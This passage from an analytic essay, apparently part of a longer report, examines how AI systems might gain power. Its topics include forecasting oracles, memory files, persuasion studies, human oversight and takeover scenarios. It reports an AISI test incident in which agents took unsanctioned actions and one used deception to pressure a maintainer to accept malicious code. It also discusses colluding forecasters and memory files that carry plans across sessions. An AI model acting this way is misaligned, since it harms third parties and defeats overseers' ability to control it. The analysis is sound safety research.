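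Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to separate code outside the Predictor. For each candidate forecast, the code queries the Predictor for the probability if that forecast were public, and keeps the forecasts that would remain correct. If there are several, it chooses among them by an explicit rule that people have audited, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted harm, which here is 5%. If no forecast is fully consistent, it can publish one that comes close. This is a sensible way to handle the bank, but it moves the influence to whoever writes the rule, and it works only if the Predictor has not already slanted its estimates.

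Consequence-invariant training is supposed to prevent that slant, and Bengio and colleagues test the idea on a simple mathematical example. A number starts at zero and goes up or down by one at each step. Any forecast between 25% and 75% that it will go up is self-fulfilling. A system with the goal of getting the number to 10 could forecast a rise whenever it was below 10 and a fall whenever it was above. Their condition rules this out because it requires the forecasts to be mirror images around zero, so any pull towards 10 comes with an equal pull towards −10. But the condition allows a pull towards zero from both sides, because that is symmetrical. The protection therefore depends on which outcomes are mirror images.

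Another remedy is to ask about a world that the forecast cannot affect. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggest that Scientist AI could predict what would happen if it did not exist, or had no influence on anything else. Armstrong's counterfactual oracle applies this idea to scoring. After the oracle writes a forecast, a random device occasionally seals it so that nobody can read it. The oracle is scored only on these sealed forecasts, once the outcome is known, because they could not have influenced it. People read the other forecasts.

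If the chance of a run is 4% when no forecast appears, a forecast of 4% has an expected loss of 0.0384 and a forecast of 98% has one of 0.922, so the oracle gains nothing by frightening depositors. The drawback is that the 4% forecast applies only to a month in which nobody reads it. Once people have read it, the true chance may be higher or lower.

The method also assumes that nothing else has the same influence as the sealed forecast. The critic of the 2025 paper objected that counterfactual questions fail if AI systems collude, and the bank example shows how this might happen. Suppose depositors follow two forecasting systems and only one forecast is sealed at a time. If the readable forecast is 98%, there will probably be a run, so the system whose forecast is sealed also scores best by predicting 98%. Each system then has a reason to give the alarming forecast as long as the other does.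 Sealing both forecasts at once would fix this, provided the testers knew about every system the depositors were reading.

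## Does it matter whether an AI can learn from experience?

Someone who tries to take power and fails may learn from the failure and try again. Most language models cannot learn in quite this way, because their weights (parameters) stay the same while people use them. But experience can change an AI system's later behavior in four ways, only two of which change the weights.

| Route | Who controls it | How long the effect lasts |
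|---|---|---|
| The current context, which is the text the model is working from | The user, the company running the system, and anyone whose text reaches the model, while an agent also adds the results of its own actions | Until the session ends or the software drops the text |
| Notes or memory files kept between sessions | Usually the agent writes them, and the company can read, edit or delete them | Until somebody, or the agent, removes them |
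| Updates to the weights during use | The developer chooses the updating rule, but users and events supply the data | Until later updates overwrite it or the developer restores an earlier copy |
| Retraining by the developer | The developer chooses the data and decides whether to release the result | As long as the new version is in use, or longer if its successors inherit the change |

Suppose an agent's payment fails because a supplier has changed banks, and the agent finds the new account number on the latest invoice. The failure stays in its context for the rest of the session, so it uses the right number. It will repeat the mistake in the next session unless it left itself a note. If the system updated its weights during use, it might become more inclined to check invoices first, in this task and in others. The developer could also collect thousands of such failures and train the next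 version on them.

Memory files matter more for power-seeking than this example suggests, because the agent writes them and can use them to carry an unfinished plan from one session to the next. A system without memory cannot do this. However, people can read these files directly, unlike changes to the weights.

### What learning would add to a bid for power

*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) treats learning as one of seven capacities that agents have to different degrees. The others are representing the world, having goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, and doing all this without outside control. A system learns, in this sense, when it notices that an outcome differs from what it expected and revises its expectations. Every action therefore also tests the system's expectations. A robotic vacuum cleaner learns this way when it wanders around a room and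 builds a map, so the capacity is not dangerous by itself.

Learning from experience would help a system that was trying to gain power against opposition. People who notice a threat change their behaviour, and a plan that relied on their old behaviour stops working. A system that learned could adapt, work out why a plan had failed, and correct the faulty step. It could also find out things missing from its training data, such as recent events or who approves payments at a particular company.

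Chai and Railton illustrate how far learning by doing can go with AlphaZero, a program that reached championship level at chess and Go by playing against itself. According to its developers, it played better as they removed human input. But AlphaZero could lose as many games as it needed to and keep playing. A system that tried to take over a company's accounts and failed would probably lose its access to them, and people would be more careful afterwards. Trial and error is therefore a poor way to learn how to seize power. A system could more easily pick up the relevant knowledge in ordinary work, where people expect mistakes and help to correct them.

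### What a system with fixed weights still has

A system whose weights never change keeps everything it learned in training. A model trained on many histories of failed coups can know the common reasons they failed without attempting one. Carlsmith names three dangerous properties (advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness), and learning during use is not one of them.

An AI can also adapt within a task without changing its weights, as when an agent reads an error message and tries a different plan. If many copies of the agent share a memory file, a lesson that one copy writes down is immediately available to all of them, whereas human colleagues have to teach one another.

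Still, fixed weights limit how much an agent can learn from experience. A context holds only so much text, and a note is useful only if the agent wrote down the right thing and reads it at the right moment. Some skills are also hard to put into words. Reading a good description of how to negotiate doesn't make someone a good negotiator, and a model that is bad at something may stay bad at it however many notes it keeps. This limit would matter more in a long campaign in unfamiliar conditions than in a short task that resembles the training data.

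Fixed weights can also preserve bad habits. Bales and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Shah and colleagues trained a system to collect virtual apples while avoiding attacks by monsters. It learned to pick up shields for protection. When the researchers moved it to environments without monsters, it kept collecting shields, although it no longer needed them. Bales and colleagues use this to illustrate goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that produces good behaviour in training but bad behaviour elsewhere. A system that could learn from its new surroundings might have dropped the habit, so an inability to learn doesn't always make a system safer.

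### Would a dangerous AI rethink its goals?

An agent that learns might revise its goal as well as find better ways to reach it. Chai and Railton note that humans mostly specify the end goals of present AI systems and leave the systems to choose subgoals and plans, but that nothing in the idea of agency requires this. Humans change their end goals as well as their plans.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, use this ability to object to the standard argument for existential risk. As they reconstruct it, the argument has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first it means general intelligence,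 like a human's but greater. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. The conclusion does not follow, because the premises use the word in different senses.

Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful. A person brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could reflect on that goal and give it up, and Müller and Cannon see no reason why a greater intellect could not do the same.

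If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the danger becomes doubtful. A chess program could threaten people only if it considered facts beyond the board, such as that it cannot win if somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep deciding what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They argue that a dangerous AI would have to think like the general. They imagine a vastly improved Go program working out that killing all humans would raise its chances of winning, and ask why it could not also consider that some things matter more than winning at Go.

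Müller and Cannon's two main claims are that a threatening AI would need this richer intelligence and that such an AI would seek ethical coherence. Bales and colleagues reply that both claims rest on controversial assumptions. They add that people have historically threatened large parts of humanity without the kind of self-examination that Müller and Cannon describe. If general intelligence and dangerous goals often go together in humans, they could do so in AI systems too.

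The reply is a persuasive argument against the idea that reflection makes an intelligent agent safe. Müller and Cannon have a point that it would be arbitrary to assume an AI could think about everything except its goals. But being able to think about a moral reason is different from acting on it. GPT-4o's sensible moral answer to Thorstad, for example, was weak evidence of how it would act. Müller and Cannon consider the possibility that an AI could have moral insight but no motivation to act on it, and they answer that anyone who relies on this possibility has to defend it. That is fair, but the opposite assumption, that an AI with moral insight would be motivated to act on it, also needs a defence before anyone relies on it for safety.

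Reflection could also lead an AI to conclusions that are bad for humans. Müller and Cannon think some arguments favour the view that human extinction would be ethically best, although they do not advocate it. They also grant that a highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, and that they may have made a mistake.

The four routes affect how much a system could change its goal by reflecting on it. If a system with fixed weights rejects its goal during one session, the change disappears with the context unless the system writes it down. A lasting change would usually require changing the weights. The same mechanism could also replace a good goal with a bad one after the developers had finished their checks.

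### Testing a system that changes

Suppose testers give an agent 3,000 independent tasks and it does nothing dangerous in any of them. If p is the chance of dangerous behaviour per task, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is at most about 0.1%. If the agent does not change, and its later tasks resemble the test tasks, the result is as informative after a year as on the first day.

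Now suppose the agent updates its weights every week, and each update has a 2% chance of introducing a dangerous tendency that later updates do not remove. After 52 weeks, the chance that at least one update has done so is 1 − 0.98^52, or about 65%. The 2% is invented, and nobody may know the figure for a real system. The original test provides almost no evidence about this risk, because the testers examined a different set of weights. They would have to keep testing the agent to find out whether it was still safe. If a thousand customers each had a copy that learned from their own work, there would soon be a thousand different systems to test.

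Memory files cause a milder form of the same problem, because the testers can delete the notes and recover exactly the system they tested, or run the tests again with the notes included. After weight updates, the developer can also go back to an earlier copy, but would lose everything useful the system has learned since. Customers who rely on the updated system might not accept that.

Tests of a model with fixed weights can still go out of date, since people may connect the model to new tools or give it unfamiliar tasks. Sienicki and Sienicki express the general problem as a gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where C_AI(t) is the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t and C_control(t) is people's combined ability to understand, monitor and interrupt what the systems do. Neither term has an agreed measure, so the formula is only shorthand, and a growing gap need not be dangerous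 if the safeguards began with a wide margin. Continual learning matters here because a model's capabilities can grow while nobody is paying attention. A fixed model usually gains capabilities only when somebody makes a change, such as adding a tool, and that person can test the system again first.

Developers can avoid much of this drawback by collecting experience from use, retraining the model at intervals and testing each version before release. This gives them some of the benefits of learning, even though the system doesn't change while people are using it.

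### Learning across generations

Through retraining, a line of models can also learn even if no single model does. Each version has fixed weights, but the next has different ones, and AI systems increasingly help to produce them. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic said that this had not happened yet and was not inevitable.

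In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. By this measure, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

"Leads" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy, with no human involved). At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, called "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and Anthropic reported no measured area at AL5, where the AI would also identify the problem and deploy the solution.

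The figure is also Anthropic's assessment of itself, drawn from internal records such as Slack messages, with its own models rating the work. Even if the ratings are accurate, Claude's share of the work may overstate its share of the progress, because the tasks it leads may be easier or less important.

An assessment two months later by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gives some idea of the effect on progress. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Staff using the most capable internal model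 estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. The gap between 12 and 1.9 suggests that they overestimated the help or that much of the extra output did not lead to better models.

METR found that human researchers remained in control and used AI largely as an assistant, although it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that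 publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers speed up too.

Humans already review few of the individual actions in this work. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. A monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person.

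## Can an AI that acts only through people take power from them?

However much an AI system learns, its outputs change nothing outside the computer until something carries them out. In a mediated environment, only people can do this, by following the system's advice, changing their minds in response to its outputs, using its code or designs, or working for it.

Advice is the simplest case. A hospital manager asks an AI which of two suppliers to use and signs with the one it recommends. The manager could have chosen the other, and can disagree next time. Persuasion changes what a person believes or wants, and an AI can begin it without being asked a question. Someone who changes her mind about a policy while chatting with an AI may vote accordingly months later without consulting it again.

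When an AI produces code or designs, a person may be involved only very briefly. An engineer reads a program that a model wrote, decides that it looks fine and installs it. This review is the engineer's one chance to notice anything harmful in the program. The program may then run for years on thousands of machines without anyone approving each thing it does.

People may also do work for a system, for money or as volunteers. Some may knowingly help an AI take power, but the others need not share the system's goal or even know that it has one. A courier, for example, doesn't usually ask what is in a parcel.

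### How much control does an adviser have?

We can use empowerment, the measure that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention for an agent's causal impact, to calculate how much of the outcome an adviser controls. Empowerment puts a number on the options an agent has. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), a survey of research on the measure, introduces the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even when they have no bottle to open, because it gives them more options.

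Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, the 2005 paper that proposed the measure, define it as the maximum information that an agent's actions can carry into its future observations. For a series of n actions beginning at time t, it is

E = max I(Aⁿ; S_{t+n})

Here Aⁿ is the series of actions and S_{t+n} is what the agent observes n steps later. I is mutual information, the average number of bits that the observation reveals about the actions. The maximum is over all the probabilities with which the agent might choose its actions. Empowerment is zero if every action leads to the same observation, and at least one bit if two actions reliably lead to different observations.

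As an illustration, suppose an adviser recommends one of two actions. With probability q, the human follows the recommendation. Otherwise the human ignores it and tosses a coin, which picks the recommended action half the time. The human therefore takes the other action with probability (1 − q)/2. If the adviser can see what the human did, its empowerment is

C = 1 − H((1 − q)/2)

where H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x). H is the binary entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain we are about an event with probability x.

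| Deference, q | Chance that the human does as recommended | Adviser's empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 0.71 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 |

The adviser is equally intelligent in every row, so its efficacy here depends only on how much the human defers to it. The relationship is far from proportional, since a human who defers half the time gives the adviser less than a fifth of a bit. By Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's cut-offs, the adviser's impact on this choice is constrained until q reaches about 0.65 and becomes comprehensive at about 0.88.

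A human who always did the opposite of what the adviser recommended would still give it a full bit of control, because it could get either action by recommending the other. The human reduces the adviser's control by deciding on independent grounds. In the example the human does this by flipping a coin, but a real person could use evidence or ask somebody else.

An adviser that people defer to only weakly can still have a lot of influence if it advises many of them. If it makes separate recommendations to 1,000 people with q = 0.5, it can't count on any one of them, but about 750 will do as it recommends, compared with about 500 if they all ignored it. A shift from 50% to 75% would be enough to decide most elections.

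Empowerment ignores how much an outcome matters, so a choice between two sandwiches can score the same as a choice between peace and war. It also counts only effects that the agent can observe. Klyubin and colleagues point out that a neurosurgeon may notice you can make a particular neuron fire, but this ability adds nothing to your empowerment if you never perceive the result. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that never finds out what its readers did has no empowerment, even if millions of them obeyed it. A low score is therefore poor evidence that an adviser is harmless.

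The measure also describes potential influence, whether or not anyone uses it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) applies it to a human who shares an environment with a robot, and uses it to score the human's situation, not to predict what the human will do. On this view, the human in the example has one bit at every value of q, because they could always choose either action. Someone who follows every recommendation has given the adviser control of the outcome but can still take it back. That power is valuable only if the person would know when to use it and still has an alternative to choose.

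Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that even well-meant advice can erode human control. In their simulations, simple learning systems made truthful recommendations without coercion, but small random biases in the recommendations could still grow and reduce the simulated humans' agency. Systems that could also affect the simulated humans' values changed those values drastically, even when their influence was only a tenth or a hundredth as strong as other influences. These effects did not require a system to seek power. But real people have friends, rival sources of advice and much richer lives than the simulated humans, so the results show how the process might work, but not whether or how quickly it would happen in practice.

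### How persuasive are AI systems?

The adviser in the example cannot change q, but a persuasive system could raise it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on how well current models can persuade people. It reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, that tested persuasion on 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations.

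In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Software assigned the partners at random, and participants were not told whether theirs was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table gives the effects relative to this group, in points on the scale.

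| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's advantage over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers chosen at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The expert debaters, who included four world champions, had good reason to try hard because the top prize was £1,000. They chose the issues themselves and did about eight hours of paid research. Hackenburg and colleagues coached the debaters by letting them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters made more factual claims afterwards, but were not significantly more persuasive.

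The AI lost its advantage over the coached humans only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a debater. Normally it replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. With those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and the number of claims closely predicted how persuasive each group was. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

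The models therefore seem to have won mainly by supplying more material, not by understanding their audience better, so we should be cautious about inferring that a much more intelligent system would be proportionally more persuasive. The result is less reassuring about present systems, because they aren't normally limited to human writing speed.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, most of the effect had worn off. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

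The fourth experiment tested whether people would act. After talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional fundraisers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. On average, those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to a fundraiser gave 6.6 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

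Persuading people to give up power would be much harder than persuading them to make these donations. The donors could lose at most £1, which the researchers had just given them, and the money went to a cause that few people oppose. They made the decision alone and within minutes. Someone who controls a power grid or an army has much more to lose, and usually has colleagues to consult, rules to follow and time to reconsider. Rivals would also argue the other side, perhaps with the help of their own AI systems. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not carry over to higher stakes, to people who would avoid such conversations, or to persuasion by someone the audience already trusts. They add that login and identity checks may prevent a persuasive system from reaching its targets.

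The results are more relevant to small decisions. A system that gained power through people might ask only for things that don't look like power, such as an exception to a rule, a larger budget or a week's delay, and somebody might agree after a good argument. The effect of a conversation fades within months, but that hardly matters for such a request. The fading is a much greater obstacle to winning lasting loyalty, unless the system can keep talking to the same people.

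### When people refuse

AI agents have already put pressure on people outside persuasion experiments. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and also supported Hackenburg and colleagues' research, disclosed an incident from its own cybersecurity testing. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the test with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

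In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It needed a human maintainer's approval and used deception to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm.

The test conditions partly explain this behaviour. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, faulty instructions also indicated that the task had no legitimate solution, although agents behaved similarly in some runs where they had what they needed. AISI could not yet tell how far the agents treated the situation as real. GitHub, which hosts the project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service. AISI declined interview requests from Scientific American and said it planned an independent review by METR.

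The maintainer's refusal fits the argument from limits, because the agent needed human cooperation and did not get it. But the agent asked for approval of a code change, which maintainers grant all the time, and it failed because this maintainer was careful. AISI says that in several cases the margin between success and failure was narrow and depended on human vigilance, not on a reliable technical barrier.

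A refusal can also do more than block one request, because the person may warn others. Suppose that each request has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 10% chance of leading to a report, and that a single report ends the attempt. If the system can keep asking, the chance that it succeeds before anyone reports it is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.10) ≈ 9%

If only one request in 1,000 leads to a report, the chance rises to about 91%. The numbers are invented, but they show that people's willingness to report a suspicious request can matter as much as their ability to resist it, since deleting a strange message protects only the person who received it.

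### The people who keep the machines running

Even a system that got everything it asked for would need electricity. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of advanced AI, uses this to argue against the idea that a powerful AI would suddenly kill everyone. Without people, power plants would stop working and nobody would replace broken parts. The processors that run AI models last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the world's most complicated supply chains, with key companies in many countries and much knowledge that engineers have never written down. An AI with long-term goals would therefore destroy its own means of achieving them if it killed everyone.

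A sufficiently capable AI might work out how to do all of this itself, but it could not be confident of succeeding without practice, and people would notice an AI system making chips or running its own power grid. AI Impacts thinks this would be much easier to detect than deception about the system's goals. Physical dependence on humans could therefore deter an early attack, and a system that waited until it was ready would have to do some of its preparation where people could see it.

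This argument applies only to systems that want to survive. AI Impacts grants that a system without long-term goals might not care about destroying itself, but argues that such a system would also have less reason to seek power. Humans sometimes kill others and themselves, so the idea of an AI that accepts its own destruction is not absurd. A system could also misjudge how much it depends on people.

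A commenter objected that the article overstates the difficulties because it never considers how an AI would try to solve them. For example, existing processors would keep working for years, and a system could use that time to build replacements. It might also need far less than the present AI industry if it started with only one data centre, a power source and a small factory. But a takeover that wrecked the world economy would make even a small operation hard to supply, because it would still need parts and materials from elsewhere.

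### What would self-sufficiency take?

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI might stop depending on humans. Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems with enough mines, factories, power plants and robots to keep multiplying if every human died. She thinks such AI will more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%.

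Cotra and Lee disagree partly about robots. Cotra notes that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and suspects that they mainly lack good enough software. If so, better AI would make existing bodies much more useful. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate. Human hands have a fine sense of touch that robots can't match, and a human body can work for decades, while a robot may run for an hour or two on a charge and soon need repairs. He remembers thinking six years earlier that small delivery robots would soon be everywhere. The company he had visited has grown a great deal, but its robots still aren't everywhere.

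Suppose companies make 10,000 adequate robots this year and double production every year. They will have made a million by the seventh year and 100 million by the fourteenth. Needing a hundred times as many robots therefore adds only seven years, so the number required matters less than when production of adequate robots begins, whether it can keep doubling, and how long each robot lasts. Lee objects that today's robots are not good enough to count toward these totals.

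Robots would also need to know how to do the work. Lee imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production, because it depends so heavily on thousands of people who know how to deal with particular faults in particular machines. Cotra replies that companies will have a strong financial incentive to train AI systems on this work. She also expects future systems to learn unfamiliar tasks quickly from textbooks and experiments. A system that could learn on the job would have a large advantage here.

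Cotra thinks robots are only one route. Very capable AI systems might also direct laboratory research that leads to small self-replicating machines closer to biology than to today's robotics. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades to develop. They mostly disagree about how fast intelligence can overcome physical obstacles, and neither can settle that by looking at current robots.

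### Control over people instead of robots

An AI does not have to be self-sufficient to rule the people who keep it running. Cotra suggests an intermediate stage in which unskilled workers wear cameras and earpieces, and an AI with the expertise they lack tells them what to do. Lee agrees that this could become technically possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but he hopes people would refuse to live that way.

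Cotra and Lee disagree about how many workers such a system would need. Cotra thinks it might need only thousands, with millions of robots doing the rest. Lee thinks it would need at least millions, because human tasks are scattered throughout the economy. If a mine in Chile supplies an essential material and its robots can do 99% of the work, someone still has to be there to do the remaining 1%. AI Impacts likewise argues that an AI would find it much harder to persuade or coerce everyone with the relevant skills than to win over a small group it could choose.

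However, rulers have never needed to persuade every one of their subjects. Stalin did not operate the Soviet Union's power stations, and most of the people who did had never met him. They worked because they needed wages and feared punishment, and one person's refusal would have achieved little. An AI that controlled a government or a large company could get people to work for it in much the same way. Many workers would carry on as before, since an engineer at a power station rarely needs to know who is ultimately in charge.

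It is hard to explain how an AI would reach that position. Stalin rose through a party that already had members, offices and police, and he had allies who expected to benefit. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, identifies the ability to take control as a separate claim in the standard argument for AI risk. One version of that claim is that AI systems would gradually gain more power and resources than humans because they are far more intelligent. Sceptics reasonably reply that intelligence alone does not yield power. Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish resources and coordination from intelligence, and regard the step from advanced intelligence to human extinction as too simple.

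Grace also questions whether capable systems would use every available route to power. She imagines an AI that tries to make Walmart as profitable as possible. It plans and forecasts like a good manager, but it doesn't try to manipulate everyone's mind, because its designers didn't build in that kind of behaviour. Such a system could greatly influence suppliers and employees without using that influence to gain control over society.

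These objections are strongest against an AI that starts with nothing but its intelligence, and weaker against one that people have already put in charge of budgets, hiring or infrastructure. Such an AI already has resources and an organisation, so it would only need to keep its position rather than outwit opponents to win one. Its usefulness might be enough to keep it there.

A reader of Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, suggested banning robots that can do the physical work only humans can do now, so that computers would still need people to maintain them. This could preserve human leverage, though mostly for people acting as a group. A data centre's operator can replace one technician who refuses to repair it, but the data centre would eventually stop if all the technicians refused. They would have to agree that something was wrong and act together, while the system they were trying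 to stop might be paying their wages and advising them.

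## When does a human in the loop prevent harm?

People can only refuse to help an AI system if they notice that something is wrong. A human in the loop has a formal chance to refuse every action, but how much protection this gives depends on the circumstances. Take the employee who approves payments that an AI agent has drafted. For her approval to be an effective check:

- She has to understand the payment, including whose account will receive it and why.
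- She needs enough time to judge it.
- She must be able to refuse, so the software has to wait for her answer and her manager has to accept a no.
- She must have no strong reason to approve, such as a bonus for each payment she processes.
- She has to decide before the effect is irreversible. An objection an hour later is no use if the bank can't recover the money.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, reach similar requirements from control theory. They argue that staying in control takes a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, with enough capacity and reaction time to deal with whatever gets in the way. If any part of the loop fails, the other parts can't make up for it. An employee with excellent judgement can't stop a harmful payment if it goes out before she sees it. They also require the goals of each part of a system to fit the goals of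 the whole. A company that wants safe payments but rewards its employee for fast ones doesn't meet this requirement.

### A false alarm and a false position

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, was on duty at the command centre of a new satellite system for detecting American missile launches. The system reported one launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds.

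Petrov later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He also had doubts about the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. He had technical training, a few minutes to think, a source of evidence apart from the satellites, and the authority to report a false alarm. Even so, he later put his chances of being right at about even. Officers above him would still have had to decide whether to retaliate, so nobody knows what would have happened if he had confirmed the attack. But he stopped the machine's error from reaching people who had even less time to examine it.

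The officers of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* had more than 30 hours to notice a navigation error. In June 1995, soon after the ship left Bermuda for Boston, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver began to estimate the ship's position from its speed and heading, without accounting for wind and currents. The main sign of the change was small letters on the display. The officers relied on these positions until the ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles off course. The US National Transportation Safety Board gave the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge system as a probable cause, along with poor training and flaws in the system's design.

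The officers could have changed course at any time, and had nothing to gain from a wrong position. A second navigation system on board would have revealed the error, but they did not regularly compare it with the GPS. The GPS had been reliable, so they saw little need to check it. Petrov, by contrast, was suspicious partly because his system was new. A machine's good record is therefore a sensible reason to trust it, but it also makes people less likely to notice when it fails.

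### Why reliable machines are hard to supervise

Psychologists call this problem automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error it can cause. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice despite having evidence against it. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the system did not prompt them. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* made both errors when they steered by false positions and did not investigate because no alarm prompted them to.

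*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people are badly placed to supervise machines. Designers automate a task because they consider human operators unreliable, but they leave operators the parts that could not be automated, which tend to be the hardest. Operators who rarely do the task lose their skill at it, yet they have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. In the meantime they must watch a display on which almost nothing happens, and even highly motivated people cannot stay attentive to one for more than about half an hour.

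Bainbridge also noted that if a computer makes decisions faster or better than its operator, the operator cannot check that each decision is correct and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. This is a serious problem for any plan to have people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

AI systems are harder to supervise than many older machines because they give fewer warnings. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) compares them with MRI scanners. Radiologists learn the scanner's common failures and can see when a patient's movement is about to spoil an image. A neural network usually gives no such sign and may express high confidence in an answer that is badly wrong, so its users have little more than its average accuracy to help them decide when to doubt it. Relying on AI can also reduce both people's knowledge and their confidence in overruling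 it, according to the paper. A reviewer who understands the work at first may therefore understand less of it after several years of approving the system's proposals.

### Experiments with wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. To establish trust, the first ten suggestions were correct. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how many mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

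| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was correct | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were usually wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Part of the difference comes from losing the benefit of good advice, so the table overstates the harm from bad advice. The researchers also simulated the product, and hospitals would hopefully not buy one that was wrong in 12 cases out of 40. But frequent errors give people more chances to become suspicious, so a more accurate product might make them less careful.

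Two recent studies of pathology found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the percentage was above 25%. In 29 others, correct advice led them to fix a mistake, so on this question the advice did slightly more harm than good. Time pressure did not change how often they made these errors, but it seemed to make them larger.

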